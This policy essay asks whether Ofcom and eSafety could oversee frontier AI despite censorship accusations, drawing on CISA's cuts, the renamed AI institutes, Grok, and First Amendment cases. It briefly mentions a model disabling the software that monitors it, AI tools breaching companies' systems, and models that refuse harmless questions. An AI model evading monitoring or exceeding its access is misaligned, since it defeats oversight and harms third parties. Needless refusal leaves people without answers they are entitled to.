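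Americans also want AI regulated, but most doubt that their government can do it well. In a survey from early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a Gallup survey of September 2025 in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products for safety. But in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). These questions were about American rules and regulators, and someone who wants age checks in Ohio may still object when a British agency fines an American website.

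### The audiences and what they can withhold

Black argues that regulators answer to several audiences, which she calls legitimacy communities, and that satisfying one can mean losing the acceptance of another. Ofcom faces conflicting demands from the Molly Rose Foundation, which wants it to act faster and more forcefully, and the State Department, which wants it to leave American websites alone. Courts also require fair procedure, which takes time. Smith says some people want to hand Ofcom a "litigation-proof cudgel", and objects that those it regulates must be able to predict what the law requires of them.

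A regulator can lose legitimacy by trying to please everyone. Black cites research on ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, which repeatedly changed its membership and procedures to meet conflicting demands and ended up with little legitimacy in anyone's eyes. She concludes that a regulator can ignore some audiences but not all of them. An AI overseer has to work out which audiences have something it can't do without.

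| Audience | What it can withhold | Effect of the speech dispute so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Home public** | Votes, tips from whistleblowers, job applications | Small, since most people want rules at least as strict |
| **Legislature** | Powers and money | Promises of repeal from Reform UK and the Australian opposition |
| **Courts** | Enforcement of the agency's orders | Defeats for eSafety over Wakeley, Elston and Baumgarten |
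| **AI developers** | Early access to models, prompt incident reports, engineers' time, release in the country | Lawsuits and delay, so far from companies that run social platforms |
| **US government** | Intelligence, help with investigations, tolerance | Visa and trade threats, and bills in Congress |

Courts are the least affected by an agency's reputation. The Australian judges ruled against eSafety because it had misread or exceeded its powers, and the agency can avoid further defeats by following the statute. Legislatures are less predictable. Repealing Australia's duty of care would not by itself affect a separate AI law, but a government that came to power promising to rein in the Commissioner might be reluctant to fund her AI work.

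Developers have the most to offer an overseer. Much of what an overseer needs is in documents it can legally demand, such as test results and security policies. It's harder to compel help with things the overseer doesn't know about. When a model behaves dangerously during training, the developer will usually know first and may be the only one who does. Without the company's engineers to explain a strange result, an overseer could also spend weeks on the wrong question. And a law that covers services offered in Britain may not reach a model that a company uses only inside its California offices.

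Recruiting staff may be another problem. An overseer needs people who could earn far more at the companies it supervises, and some of them might not want to join an agency with a reputation for censorship. Others might join because the agency has real powers. There isn't good evidence either way.

The US government can withhold intelligence that no developer can replace. American agencies may learn that a foreign state has stolen a model, or is using one to plan an attack, before the British or Australian governments do. Britain and Australia are close intelligence partners of the United States, so some of this would probably reach their governments whichever agency oversaw AI. The overseer's access could then depend on whether the US government was willing to let a regulator see it.

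### Compliance without goodwill

One reply is that developers who want to sell in a country have to deal with its overseer, whether or not they like it. Meta and X still deal with Ofcom while fighting it in court, and the leading American AI developers also have British businesses to protect. Black's theory partly supports this reply, because she thinks legitimacy is most critical for private regulators, which can't fall back on the law as Ofcom and eSafety can.

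But she also cites research showing that people's compliance with state regulators can depend heavily on whether they think the regulator is legitimate. And a British or Australian agency can use legal force only as far as its own courts can reach. When it wants a developer to change a model everywhere, or to share one that the developer has never sold in Britain, the agency is closer to Black's private regulators and has to persuade the developer.

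Unwilling compliance also tends to be slow and narrow, as X's 29-month dispute over eSafety's questions showed. A resentful AI developer could answer each question literally, on the last permitted day, and volunteer nothing. That might be good enough for yearly risk assessments, but it would be useless when the regulator needs immediate warning that a model has helped someone attack a hospital.

A developer can also threaten to withhold its products. It could delay a model's release in Britain or Australia and blame the regulator. Businesses that use the developer's tools would complain to ministers, who might decide that the regulator was asking for too much. A company loses less revenue by delaying a release in a smaller market, so Australia is more exposed than Britain. The threat is less convincing when the company already has large contracts in the country or when several countries make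 the same demand.

### Testing the first two premises

The argument against these agencies works only if a single audience both regards them as censors (the first premise) and can offer cooperation that an AI overseer needs (the second premise).

For the domestic public, the first premise is mostly false, though the second is true in the long run. Many Britons expect the Act to lead to censorship, but large majorities want its rules, and the most common complaint about Ofcom seems to be that it is too weak. In the legislatures, the first premise is true of particular parties, which become a problem for an overseer if they win power.

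Developers clearly satisfy the second premise, at least for early access and incident reports, but it is less certain that they satisfy the first. Google, Meta and X all build AI models, and all have warned that the British or Australian law could lead to censorship. But a company can allege censorship in a dispute over costs and still think it could work with the regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic were not parties to the High Court case over Ofcom's information notices, and a company that runs no social network has less reason to hold the agencies' record on online speech against them.

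The US government fits both premises best. Senior officials have called these agencies censors, and an overseer would want American intelligence and help. Even here the second premise holds only partly, because Ofcom or eSafety could inspect a model on sale in its own country without Washington's help. The agencies could lose early warning and cooperation on models they can't legally reach, which would seriously weaken their oversight but not make it impossible. That loss also depends on American officials holding a regulator's record on speech against its work on AI.

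## Whether distrust over speech spreads to an agency's other work

The third premise of the argument against Ofcom and eSafety is that distrust over their handling of speech would spread to their work on AI. Neither agency has supervised frontier AI, so there is no direct test. The nearest evidence comes from the United States, where several bodies were accused of censorship while also doing other work.

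Spillover of this kind could happen in four ways, and each would leave different evidence:

- **Lawmakers cut funds or powers.** Budgets would show cuts to work unrelated to speech, with censorship given as a reason.
- **Companies stop cooperating.** Firms would withhold voluntary help on other subjects, while still giving it to agencies with no record on speech.
- **Foreign governments retaliate.** They would hold back intelligence, trade terms or joint research in some field other than online speech.
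- **The agency avoids contested work.** It would drop useful tasks so as not to attract the accusation again.

If the same things also happened to agencies that nobody accused of censorship, the cause was probably something other than speech.

### The Disinformation Governance Board

In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. The board was an internal working group for coordinating the department's agencies' responses to false information, and it had no power to order posts removed. The department explained this badly. Republicans compared the board to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The department suspended it on 18 May, three weeks after the announcement, and abolished it on 24 August.

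The distrust did little visible damage to the rest of the department, which also runs border control, airport security and disaster relief. Congress increased the department's budget for the following year. It was large enough to drop a small new unit and carry on, which eSafety couldn't do because nearly all its work deals with online harm.

### CISA

The same department contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018. CISA protects government networks and helps operators of power grids, water systems and other essential services protect theirs. It is the closest American parallel to an AI overseer that also does some work on speech, because its technical work depends heavily on companies choosing to share information.

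During the 2020 election, CISA ran a "Rumor Control" website that corrected false claims about voting. It also forwarded election officials' reports of false posts to social media companies. President Trump dismissed CISA's director, Chris Krebs, after Krebs said the vote was secure. In June 2023, Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee accused CISA of helping to censor Americans, and that September about half of House Republicans voted to cut its budget by a quarter, but the proposal failed.

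By then CISA had largely given up the contested work. It stopped forwarding posts before the 2022 elections and has said it ended its misinformation work under President Biden, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA*. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the main lawsuit over officials' contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the removals at issue.

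None of this protected CISA when Trump returned to office. The cuts began with the people closest to the controversy. In February 2025, NPR (2025) reported that CISA had put its misinformation staff and ten regional election security advisers on leave, and Votebeat's *Trump's cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025) reported about 130 dismissals. In March, the government stopped funding a centre that sent local election offices free warnings about cyber threats. By April, officials were planning to remove about 1,300 people across the agency. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) linked the plan to White House anger over CISA's supposed suppression of conservative views.

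In May the White House asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by $491 million, or 17%. The budget director, Russell Vought, wrote that some of the agency's offices had served as "a hub in the Censorship Industrial Complex". But CISA's former executive director, Brandon Wales, had testified in January that its work on false information cost less than $2 million a year when the agency last checked, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

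Detailed budget documents later put the total cut at about $495 million and showed which parts of the agency would lose money. The figures below are from Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce* (2025) and eSecurity Planet's *Trump’s 2026 Budget Guts CISA*, which give different figures for risk analysis.

| Part of CISA | Proposed cut for 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Election security** | $39.6 million |
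| **Work with companies and other partners** | $62.2 million |
| **Analysis of risks to essential services** | $70 million or $97.4 million |
| **Regional support for businesses and local governments** | $46.2 million |
| **Cyber defence education and training** | $45 million |

Election security made up 8% of the proposed cut, and much of that was ordinary protection against hackers. The misinformation work would account for less than half of 1%. More than nine-tenths of the cut was therefore to work unrelated to elections or speech, although Vought had given censorship as a reason for it. On its face, this is strong evidence of spillover by the first route.

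Cuts proposed at other agencies weaken the case that the dispute over speech caused CISA's cuts. The same White House budget proposed cutting the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, which protects the electric grid, by 19% and its staff by more than 30%. That office had no comparable dispute over speech, yet its proposed cut was proportionally slightly larger than CISA's. The FBI would have lost $560 million and nearly 1,900 staff. CISA would probably have shrunk anyway under an administration that was cutting much of the federal government. The censorship charge seems to have affected who left first and how officials justified the remaining cuts.

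Trump also had a more personal grievance against CISA, which ProPublica describes as having repeatedly disproved his claims about a stolen election. This grievance overlaps with the dispute over speech, but part of it was about what CISA itself published. An AI overseer with no power over anyone's posts could provoke similar anger by publishing an unwelcome test result.

Congress protected CISA more than the White House did. In January 2026 House and Senate negotiators agreed to give it $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than before, and set aside $20 million to fill critical jobs in programmes such as threat hunting. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) also reports that the agreement barred CISA from cutting staff below the level it needed to do its legal duties. The law Congress passed in April even directed CISA to continue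 its election security programme. But CISA had already lost about a third of its workforce, and in September two senior Democrats complained in a letter released by Senator Padilla's office (2026) that the centre for local election offices had still not received any of the money.

Companies and state officials lost trust in CISA, but mostly because of the cuts to the agency, not its earlier work on misinformation, according to the reporting. In Nextgov/FCW's *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026), officials from Michigan and Georgia say the cuts strained their relations with the agency. In October 2025, CISA laid off almost everyone in the division that dealt with infrastructure companies, foreign governments and universities. A judge ruled the layoffs invalid in December and CISA rehired the staff, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A water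 company that loses its contacts at CISA will share less information with the agency, whatever the company thinks about censorship.

The accusation has also lasted much longer than the work that prompted it. The White House's 2027 budget reused the previous year's language and proposed to end programmes that CISA had already closed. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the plan would remove about 867 positions and end inspections of high-risk chemical plants while keeping money for threat hunting. Nobody yet has a full account of the damage, and House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog in August 2026 to find out what CISA can no longer do, according to DiMolfetta's *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (2026).

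### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory was a university research centre and had no power over anybody. In 2020 it helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to platforms. Jordan's committee subpoenaed Stanford's records in 2023. That year, America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued Stanford and other researchers on behalf of Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist, and Jim Hoft, who runs the website Gateway Pundit. Platforms had moderated posts by both of them.

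By early July 2026 Judge Terry Doughty had dismissed the case. In 2023 he had written that the Biden administration's contacts with platforms arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history". But he found no evidence that the researchers had reported Hines's post to Facebook. The post was about ending the public health emergency, which the election project did not monitor. Hines and Hoft therefore could not trace their injury to the people they had sued, so they lacked standing. The ruling did not decide whether the researchers had been right to report other people's posts.

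The dismissal of the lawsuit against disinformation researchers came too late to help them much. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), which openly supports the researchers, reports that many of them cut back their work or changed jobs during the three years of litigation, and that Stanford's observatory effectively shut down. Stanford denied in 2024 that it was dismantling the observatory and said its child safety work would continue. If that work did continue, the damage fell mainly on election research, and the observatory's other work partly survived.

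The observatory was accused of censorship even though it had no content mandate, so lacking one would not fully protect an AI overseer from the same accusation. Its accusers also did not need to win in court, because defending the case was costly enough.

### The renamed AI institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models. Neither institute could order a post removed, but both governments still distanced them from questions of speech in 2025. This looks like the fourth route, avoiding contested work.

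On 14 February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said that the United States would not allow American AI to become a tool of censorship. British ministers may have wanted to reassure Washington, though the timing is the main evidence for that.

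The AI Security Institute kept its central job of testing models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way and with recruiting leading technical staff despite paying less than companies do. The institute also kept some subjects close to politics, and lists among its main work a study of how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*. It can study how a model changes someone's mind without deciding what the model may say. Research on bias is now harder to defend, which is a loss for people whom an automated system might unfairly refuse a job or a loan.

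The institute does not regulate speech, but it still has no guaranteed access to models. It cannot legally compel a company to share one, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its arrangement with the developers "has been under threat". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of powers to compel access among ten gaps in British policy. If the institute struggles to keep companies' help without any record of regulating content, distrust over speech can't be the only reason that companies hold back.

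In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example of the institute censoring anyone, and it had tested models under voluntary agreements with developers.

CAISI also kept much of its old work. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how CAISI and the British institute had found weaknesses in their systems. CAISI also still judges some of what models say, though it now looks for different content. Its evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published that same month, measured how often they repeated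 Chinese Communist Party narratives.

CAISI's new instructions included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A British or Australian overseer would want CAISI as a partner, but CAISI might oppose its demands for test results.

The Trump administration has since expanded testing. In August 2026 it finished designing voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). This was days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House still had not published the framework a month later. But officials who call other agencies censors evidently accept some AI testing when they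 control it and the purpose is security.

### Ofcom and eSafety's other work

Ofcom's work on telecoms and spectrum is a more direct test. There is no prominent case of a phone company refusing to deal with Ofcom over its record on speech. The most telling example is probably Elon Musk, whose company X accuses Ofcom of threatening free speech while his satellite internet service, Starlink, operates in Britain under Ofcom licences.

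This shows that a company can fight an agency in one field and work with it in another. It is weaker evidence that a company would help voluntarily, because Starlink needs a licence to operate lawfully, whereas an AI developer has more choice about whether to report a strange result early.

The censorship accusations have not stopped British ministers from proposing new work for Ofcom. In November 2025, while 4chan was suing Ofcom in Washington, they introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make Ofcom a regulator of data centres. This is security work, which is much closer to overseeing AI developers than to judging posts. Britain's competition, data protection and financial regulators have also continued to work with Ofcom on AI through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Their cooperation is only modest evidence that distrust has not spread, because they had no quarrel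 with Ofcom to begin with.

Parliament gave eSafety more powers in November 2026, months after the Federal Court ruled against it over Celine Baumgarten's post. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) describes the new law as a significant step towards holding technology companies accountable. But eSafety does so little work outside online safety that any spread of distrust to that work would be hard to see.

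CISA fared differently partly because its accusers ran the US government, so they could put its staff on leave and close its offices. American officials have no such control over Ofcom or eSafety. A change of government in either agency's own country could threaten it, and eSafety is more exposed because it depends on the federal budget and the opposition has promised to repeal the duty of care.

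Retaliation from abroad is more likely to have happened already. The technology agreement that Washington paused in December 2025 covered AI, including cooperation between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. If British digital rules were part of the reason for the pause, a dispute over online regulation interrupted work on AI safety. But the pause doesn't seem to have ended all contact. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, October 2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China.

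### Do Americans cite these agencies against AI oversight?

There is little direct evidence that distrust over speech spreads to an agency's other work. The clearest example is *Just When You Thought the Censorship Complex Was Dead* (Becker, 2026), a column on the conservative American site RedState that links Australia's duty of care to censorship and AI regulation. One column is weak evidence of how common the argument is, and this one is about an online safety law rather than testing models for dangerous abilities.

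Two other examples resemble distrust over speech spreading to an agency's other work, but don't quite fit. Bushnell (2026), in *Australia's Coming Censorship Machine*, warns that the Australian law would give the government power over what people see "from Instagram to ChatGPT". The law does cover chatbots, so he is objecting to content rules reaching a new product. Preston Byrne's argument that the GRANITE Act would protect AI development is about the scope of a bill, and he would presumably apply it to any foreign agency.

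Vance's speech in Paris is the best evidence that distrust over speech extends to AI regulation among senior officials. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, an online safety law, while arguing against heavy regulation of AI. An official could easily do the same with British or Australian law. But Vance did not use Ofcom or eSafety as an example, and his other objections were about innovation and the burden on companies.

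General hostility to regulation explains much of this at least as well as distrust over speech does. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, complained mainly that it would slow innovation and harm developers who release their models openly. No online safety regulator was involved, and the governor vetoed the bill anyway. Lutnick objected to censorship and regulation together when he renamed an institute that did neither. *Who Gets to Define Harm?* (Klein and Klein, 2026) describes the US embassy's opposition to Australia's duty of care as part of a consistent global campaign. If so, that campaign would probably reach an Australian AI regulator too, even one with no role in regulating online speech.

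Still, the censorship charge can strengthen opposition that already exists. A company that resents inspections has to explain its own interest in avoiding them, but an accusation of censorship can win over people who have no stake in the company. According to the investigation that Masnick and Beadon quote, the "war on censorship" helped dismantle agencies including CISA, the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and USAID, the American foreign aid agency. In CISA's case, the government's budget cutting and an old grudge also contributed.

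The third premise therefore seems too strong as a general rule. Distrust over speech can spread to security work when hostile officials control an agency's staff or money, and CISA is a serious example. Such distrust could plausibly also affect how American developers and officials work with Ofcom or eSafety, but there is little direct evidence of this so far. The evidence would be much stronger if a developer had refused one of these agencies help that it willingly gave another regulator with the same legal powers.

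## Whether overseeing frontier AI is a form of speech regulation

Distrust over speech only has to spread if the AI work is about something other than speech. An overseer that decided what chatbots may tell people would face the censorship charge directly. The third premise therefore depends partly on which kind of rule the overseer enforces:

- **Output rules** limit what a model may say or show, or make the developer limit it. A rule that chatbots must not encourage suicide is one example.
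- **Capability rules** concern what a model could help someone do, and how securely the developer builds and runs it. Examples are a duty to find out whether a model could help a novice make nerve gas, and a duty to stop thieves from copying the model.

Officials may have to read a model's words under both kinds of rule, since an obvious way to find out whether a model can help make nerve gas is to ask it. A chemist who checks the answer decides whether the instructions would work, and another chemist with different politics should reach the same conclusion. But an official who enforces an output rule has to decide whether the words are acceptable, for example whether a conversation is too sexual for a 15-year-old, and people with different values will disagree about that.

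Capability rules also address dangers that output rules can miss. A developer can train a model to refuse a request, or add a filter to block it, without removing the model's ability to fulfill it. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can often remove these protections. An overseer that checked only the public chatbot's answers would learn little about that risk.

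### Grok and the British rules on chatbots

Ofcom's investigation of X is mainly about Grok's output. In early January 2026, people were using the Grok chatbot account on X to make sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Musk said Britain wanted to suppress free speech (PoliticsHome, *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery*, 2026). Ofcom's position was that it "is not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts to take down (Advanced Television, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

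Musk's accusation is weaker here than in most disputes over lawful posts. Sharing an intimate image of someone without consent is a crime in Britain, and since 6 February 2026 so is creating one. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, also makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Britain has since adopted its own 48-hour duty, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

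Ofcom's investigation of X was still open on 14 October 2026, nine months after it began, with no provisional decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts that had not proved their age could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case without making a finding, and narrowed the investigation to X's duties over illegal content. It plans another update before the end of the year.

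Ofcom could investigate how illegal images spread on X, but not their creation in Grok's standalone app. As Ofcom (2026) explained in February, the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to one user, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it generally excludes images the chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other. By contrast, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* confirms that the Act treats an AI-made image in a social media post like any other image.

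On 3 February, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into both X and xAI, the company that makes Grok. It is asking whether they used personal data lawfully and whether xAI built in adequate safeguards. These questions extend to how xAI developed the model, and the regulator can answer most of them without deciding what people may post.

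Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* reports that Ofcom opened a second case in January, into the company behind the generative AI service Joi.com. Ofcom had already fined an AI "nudification" site for lacking robust age checks.

Ministers now want to close the gap that protected the standalone Grok app. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it is about how, not whether, to bring standalone chatbots under the Act. The plan would create a new category of AI services under Ofcom. A culture department press release, DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), says the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Ministers expect to lay regulations in Parliament in 2027.

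Ministers would use the power in section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It is limited to illegal content and crime, so they could not use it simply to stop chatbots from saying lawful things ministers dislike. Parliament would also have to approve the regulations.

But the power extends a little beyond output. Ministers can impose duties concerning the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", which include terrorism and fraud. A chatbot could help someone plan an attack without producing any sentence that is illegal in itself. To prevent this, a developer would have to know what its model can help people do. Ofcom could therefore ask some of the same questions as a frontier AI overseer.

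The change could also give OpenAI and Anthropic their own reason to resent Ofcom's work on speech, because Ofcom could fine them over what their chatbots say. An engineer who has spent a month defending to Ofcom what a chatbot said may be less willing to call the agency about a strange test result.

### AI companions and models built for abuse

Australia already has rules on what AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner, can output. In September 2025 eSafety registered industry codes that require these services to keep children away from sexual conversations and material about self-harm, and the rules for companions took effect in March 2026. In October 2025 eSafety also sent information notices to four companion companies, asking how they protected children. Ofcom is studying the same services and published *Artificial Intimacy* in November 2026.

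The censorship charge is stronger against these codes than in the Grok case, because much of the material they cover is lawful for adults. An adult who has to prove her age before a private conversation with a chatbot has the same complaint as someone who has to prove it to use a website. Yet American states are making similar rules. In October 2025, for example, California required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

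Britain has also made a rule that falls between the two groups. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The offence applies to the model even before it has produced an image, so in form it is a capability rule. But the only reason for the rule is the content of the images. Few people would call it censorship, which suggests that a rule's subject can matter as much as its form.

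### Where the rules fall

| Rule | What officials have to judge | Closeness to judging speech |
|---|---|---|
| **eSafety's companion codes** | Whether a service keeps children from material that adults may see | Very close |
| **Ofcom's case against X over Grok** | Whether X does enough about illegal images | Close, but limited to crimes |
| **British ban on models optimised for child abuse images** | What someone designed the model to make | In between |
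| **Tests for help with weapons or hacking** | Whether the help would work | Distant, although testers read answers |
| **Incident reports** | Whether a listed event happened | Depends on the list |
| **Security controls** | Whether someone could steal or tamper with the model | Almost none |

Whether incident reporting regulates speech depends largely on how the law defines an incident. If the definition covers the theft of a model, or a model disabling the software that monitors it, developers report security failures. If it also covers "harmful misinformation", developers have to decide which answers were misinformation and report them to the state, which would give critics a real complaint about speech regulation.

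The power to halt a model is harder to classify. An overseer might use it because thieves had copied the weights, a reason unrelated to the model's output. But the order would cut off every lawful conversation people were having with the model. It would resemble blocking a whole website, which Ofcom describes as a significant intervention because of its effect on free expression.

### Weapons instructions and political persuasion

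A rule against AI models explaining how to make biological weapons limits speech based on its content, and is among the rules an overseer of frontier AI would most want. Senator Cantwell's uranium example, from the debate on the JAWBONE Act, involved a request for this kind of limit.

American law gives such instructions less protection than most speech. A federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending or knowing that they will use it for violence. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But these rules depend heavily on what the speaker intended or knew, and a chatbot usually has little information about the person asking.

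The US government's best-known attempt to suppress weapons information also failed. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

An overseer could reduce the problem by setting a required result and leaving the model's exact words to the developer. For example, it could require that a novice with access to the model be no more likely to produce a dangerous pathogen than a novice with a search engine, which testers could check by experiment. The developer might still make the model refuse too much, so that a student who asked how viruses spread would get no answer. Critics object to Ofcom's systems duties for the same reason. The overseer would therefore need to count wrongful refusals as well as dangerous answers.

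Political persuasion is harder, because there may be no agreed harm to measure. An overseer can study how far a chatbot shifts people's opinions on taxes without deciding which opinions the chatbot may defend. Britain's AI Security Institute already does this kind of research. A legal limit on persuasion, however, would require officials to decide which subjects are political and how much persuasion is too much, and a chatbot might break the limit just by making a good argument.

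A California case shows how an American court might react. The state banned some deceptive AI-generated material about elections, and the maker of a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the ban under the First Amendment. Rules that require a chatbot to identify itself as a machine, or that forbid it to pose as a named official, would be easier to defend because they don't depend on what the chatbot argues.

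An overseer whose remit included political persuasion by AI would therefore face much of the dispute that now surrounds Ofcom and eSafety, even if it were a new agency that had never regulated a social network.

### Is a model's output protected speech in America?

The First Amendment does not bind Ofcom or eSafety, but an American court would apply it to any order they tried to enforce there.

The best-known case on chatbot output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued the company, which argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained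 why words strung together by a language model should count.

Conway's ruling left open the possibility that chatbot output can be speech, and she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. An American reader has some right to receive a foreign pamphlet even if its author has no First Amendment rights, and a similar argument could protect people who want to read a chatbot's answers.

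Conway also made a distinction similar to the one between output and capability. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check might be such a defect. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her ruling.

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote about the 4chan ruling, and two colleagues have argued that the First Amendment should generally protect AI output, largely because of the rights of the people who create and use the models. If courts accept this, a rule about a chatbot's political answers would be about as hard to defend in America as a rule about a newspaper's political coverage, but it would hardly affect a duty to keep model weights secure.

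### Can a government make companies explain themselves?

An overseer would spend much of its time demanding information from companies, and the First Amendment sometimes protects them from being forced to speak, as well as from being silenced. Two cases that X brought against state laws support different conclusions.

A California law required large social media companies to tell the state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and what they did about each. In September 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The judges thought it made companies take a position on controversial categories of speech. They applied strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

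New York passed a law covering almost the same subjects, with fines of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X challenged that law too, and John Cronan, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed the case on 26 August 2026. *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Cronan saw the law as requiring "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about X's policies. He compared it to making Burger King disclose calories, which are facts even though the company chose its menu. He therefore applied a test that was much easier for the state to meet, under which the disclosure only had to be reasonably related to New York's interest in informing users.

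The two rulings are hard to reconcile because the laws required such similar disclosures. The California ruling probably matters more to AI developers for now. Cronan's decision binds no other judge, while the California ruling comes from an appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in the state, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

Most of the information a frontier AI overseer would ask for looks more like a calorie count than a definition of extremism. How many times a model completed a hacking test and whether a company keeps its weights on an isolated network are both matters of fact. Asking how the developer defines "harmful political bias" would be much closer to the California case.

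A duty to publish a safety policy is a harder case. A 2025 California law requires large frontier AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that does not believe its models pose such risks could object that the law forces it to discuss an opinion it rejects. The state could reply that the company writes its own policy and only has to describe what it does. That reply would be weaker if officials also dictated which risks the company had to call serious. An overseer that mainly wants to check security could avoid part of the dispute by asking for a confidential report, though the public would then learn less.

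### Bias and Washington's own rules on output

Rules against AI bias can aim to prevent a system from unfairly refusing people jobs or loans, which is mostly a matter of conduct. They can also involve deciding whether a chatbot's answers are politically slanted, which is a judgment about speech. The US government has become involved in both.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models' answers. The order covers purchases, and a government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to restrict what others say. But developers often sell much the same model to everyone, so the terms of a federal contract could affect the answers that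 other customers get.

A second order, in December 2025, targeted state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome, including any that make models "alter their truthful outputs". The order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, warning that it might force models to produce false results, even though the law was about decisions such as hiring and lending.

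The December order also weakens the argument that capability rules are safe from this charge. It required the Commerce Department to list state laws that may compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Under a broad reading, that list could include a transparency law about dangerous capabilities.

Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, has introduced a Preventing AI Censorship Act that would let Americans take legal action against federal employees who pressure AI companies to filter viewpoints or distort answers. Her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* notes that the White House's March 2026 framework for AI asked Congress for such protection. Hageman (2026), in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, links the bill to her work on a House panel that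 investigated alleged federal censorship of online speech. The bill is a more direct sign of spillover than one columnist's complaint about Australia, though it targets the American government.

The US administration does not object to every rule about output. Under the December order, officials may not propose overriding state laws on child safety, and the administration runs its own tests of whether AI models will help with weapons. It objects most strongly to rules that touch on politics, identity or disputed facts. A foreign agency might therefore get less criticism for an output rule about child abuse images than for a capability test that measured political persuasion.

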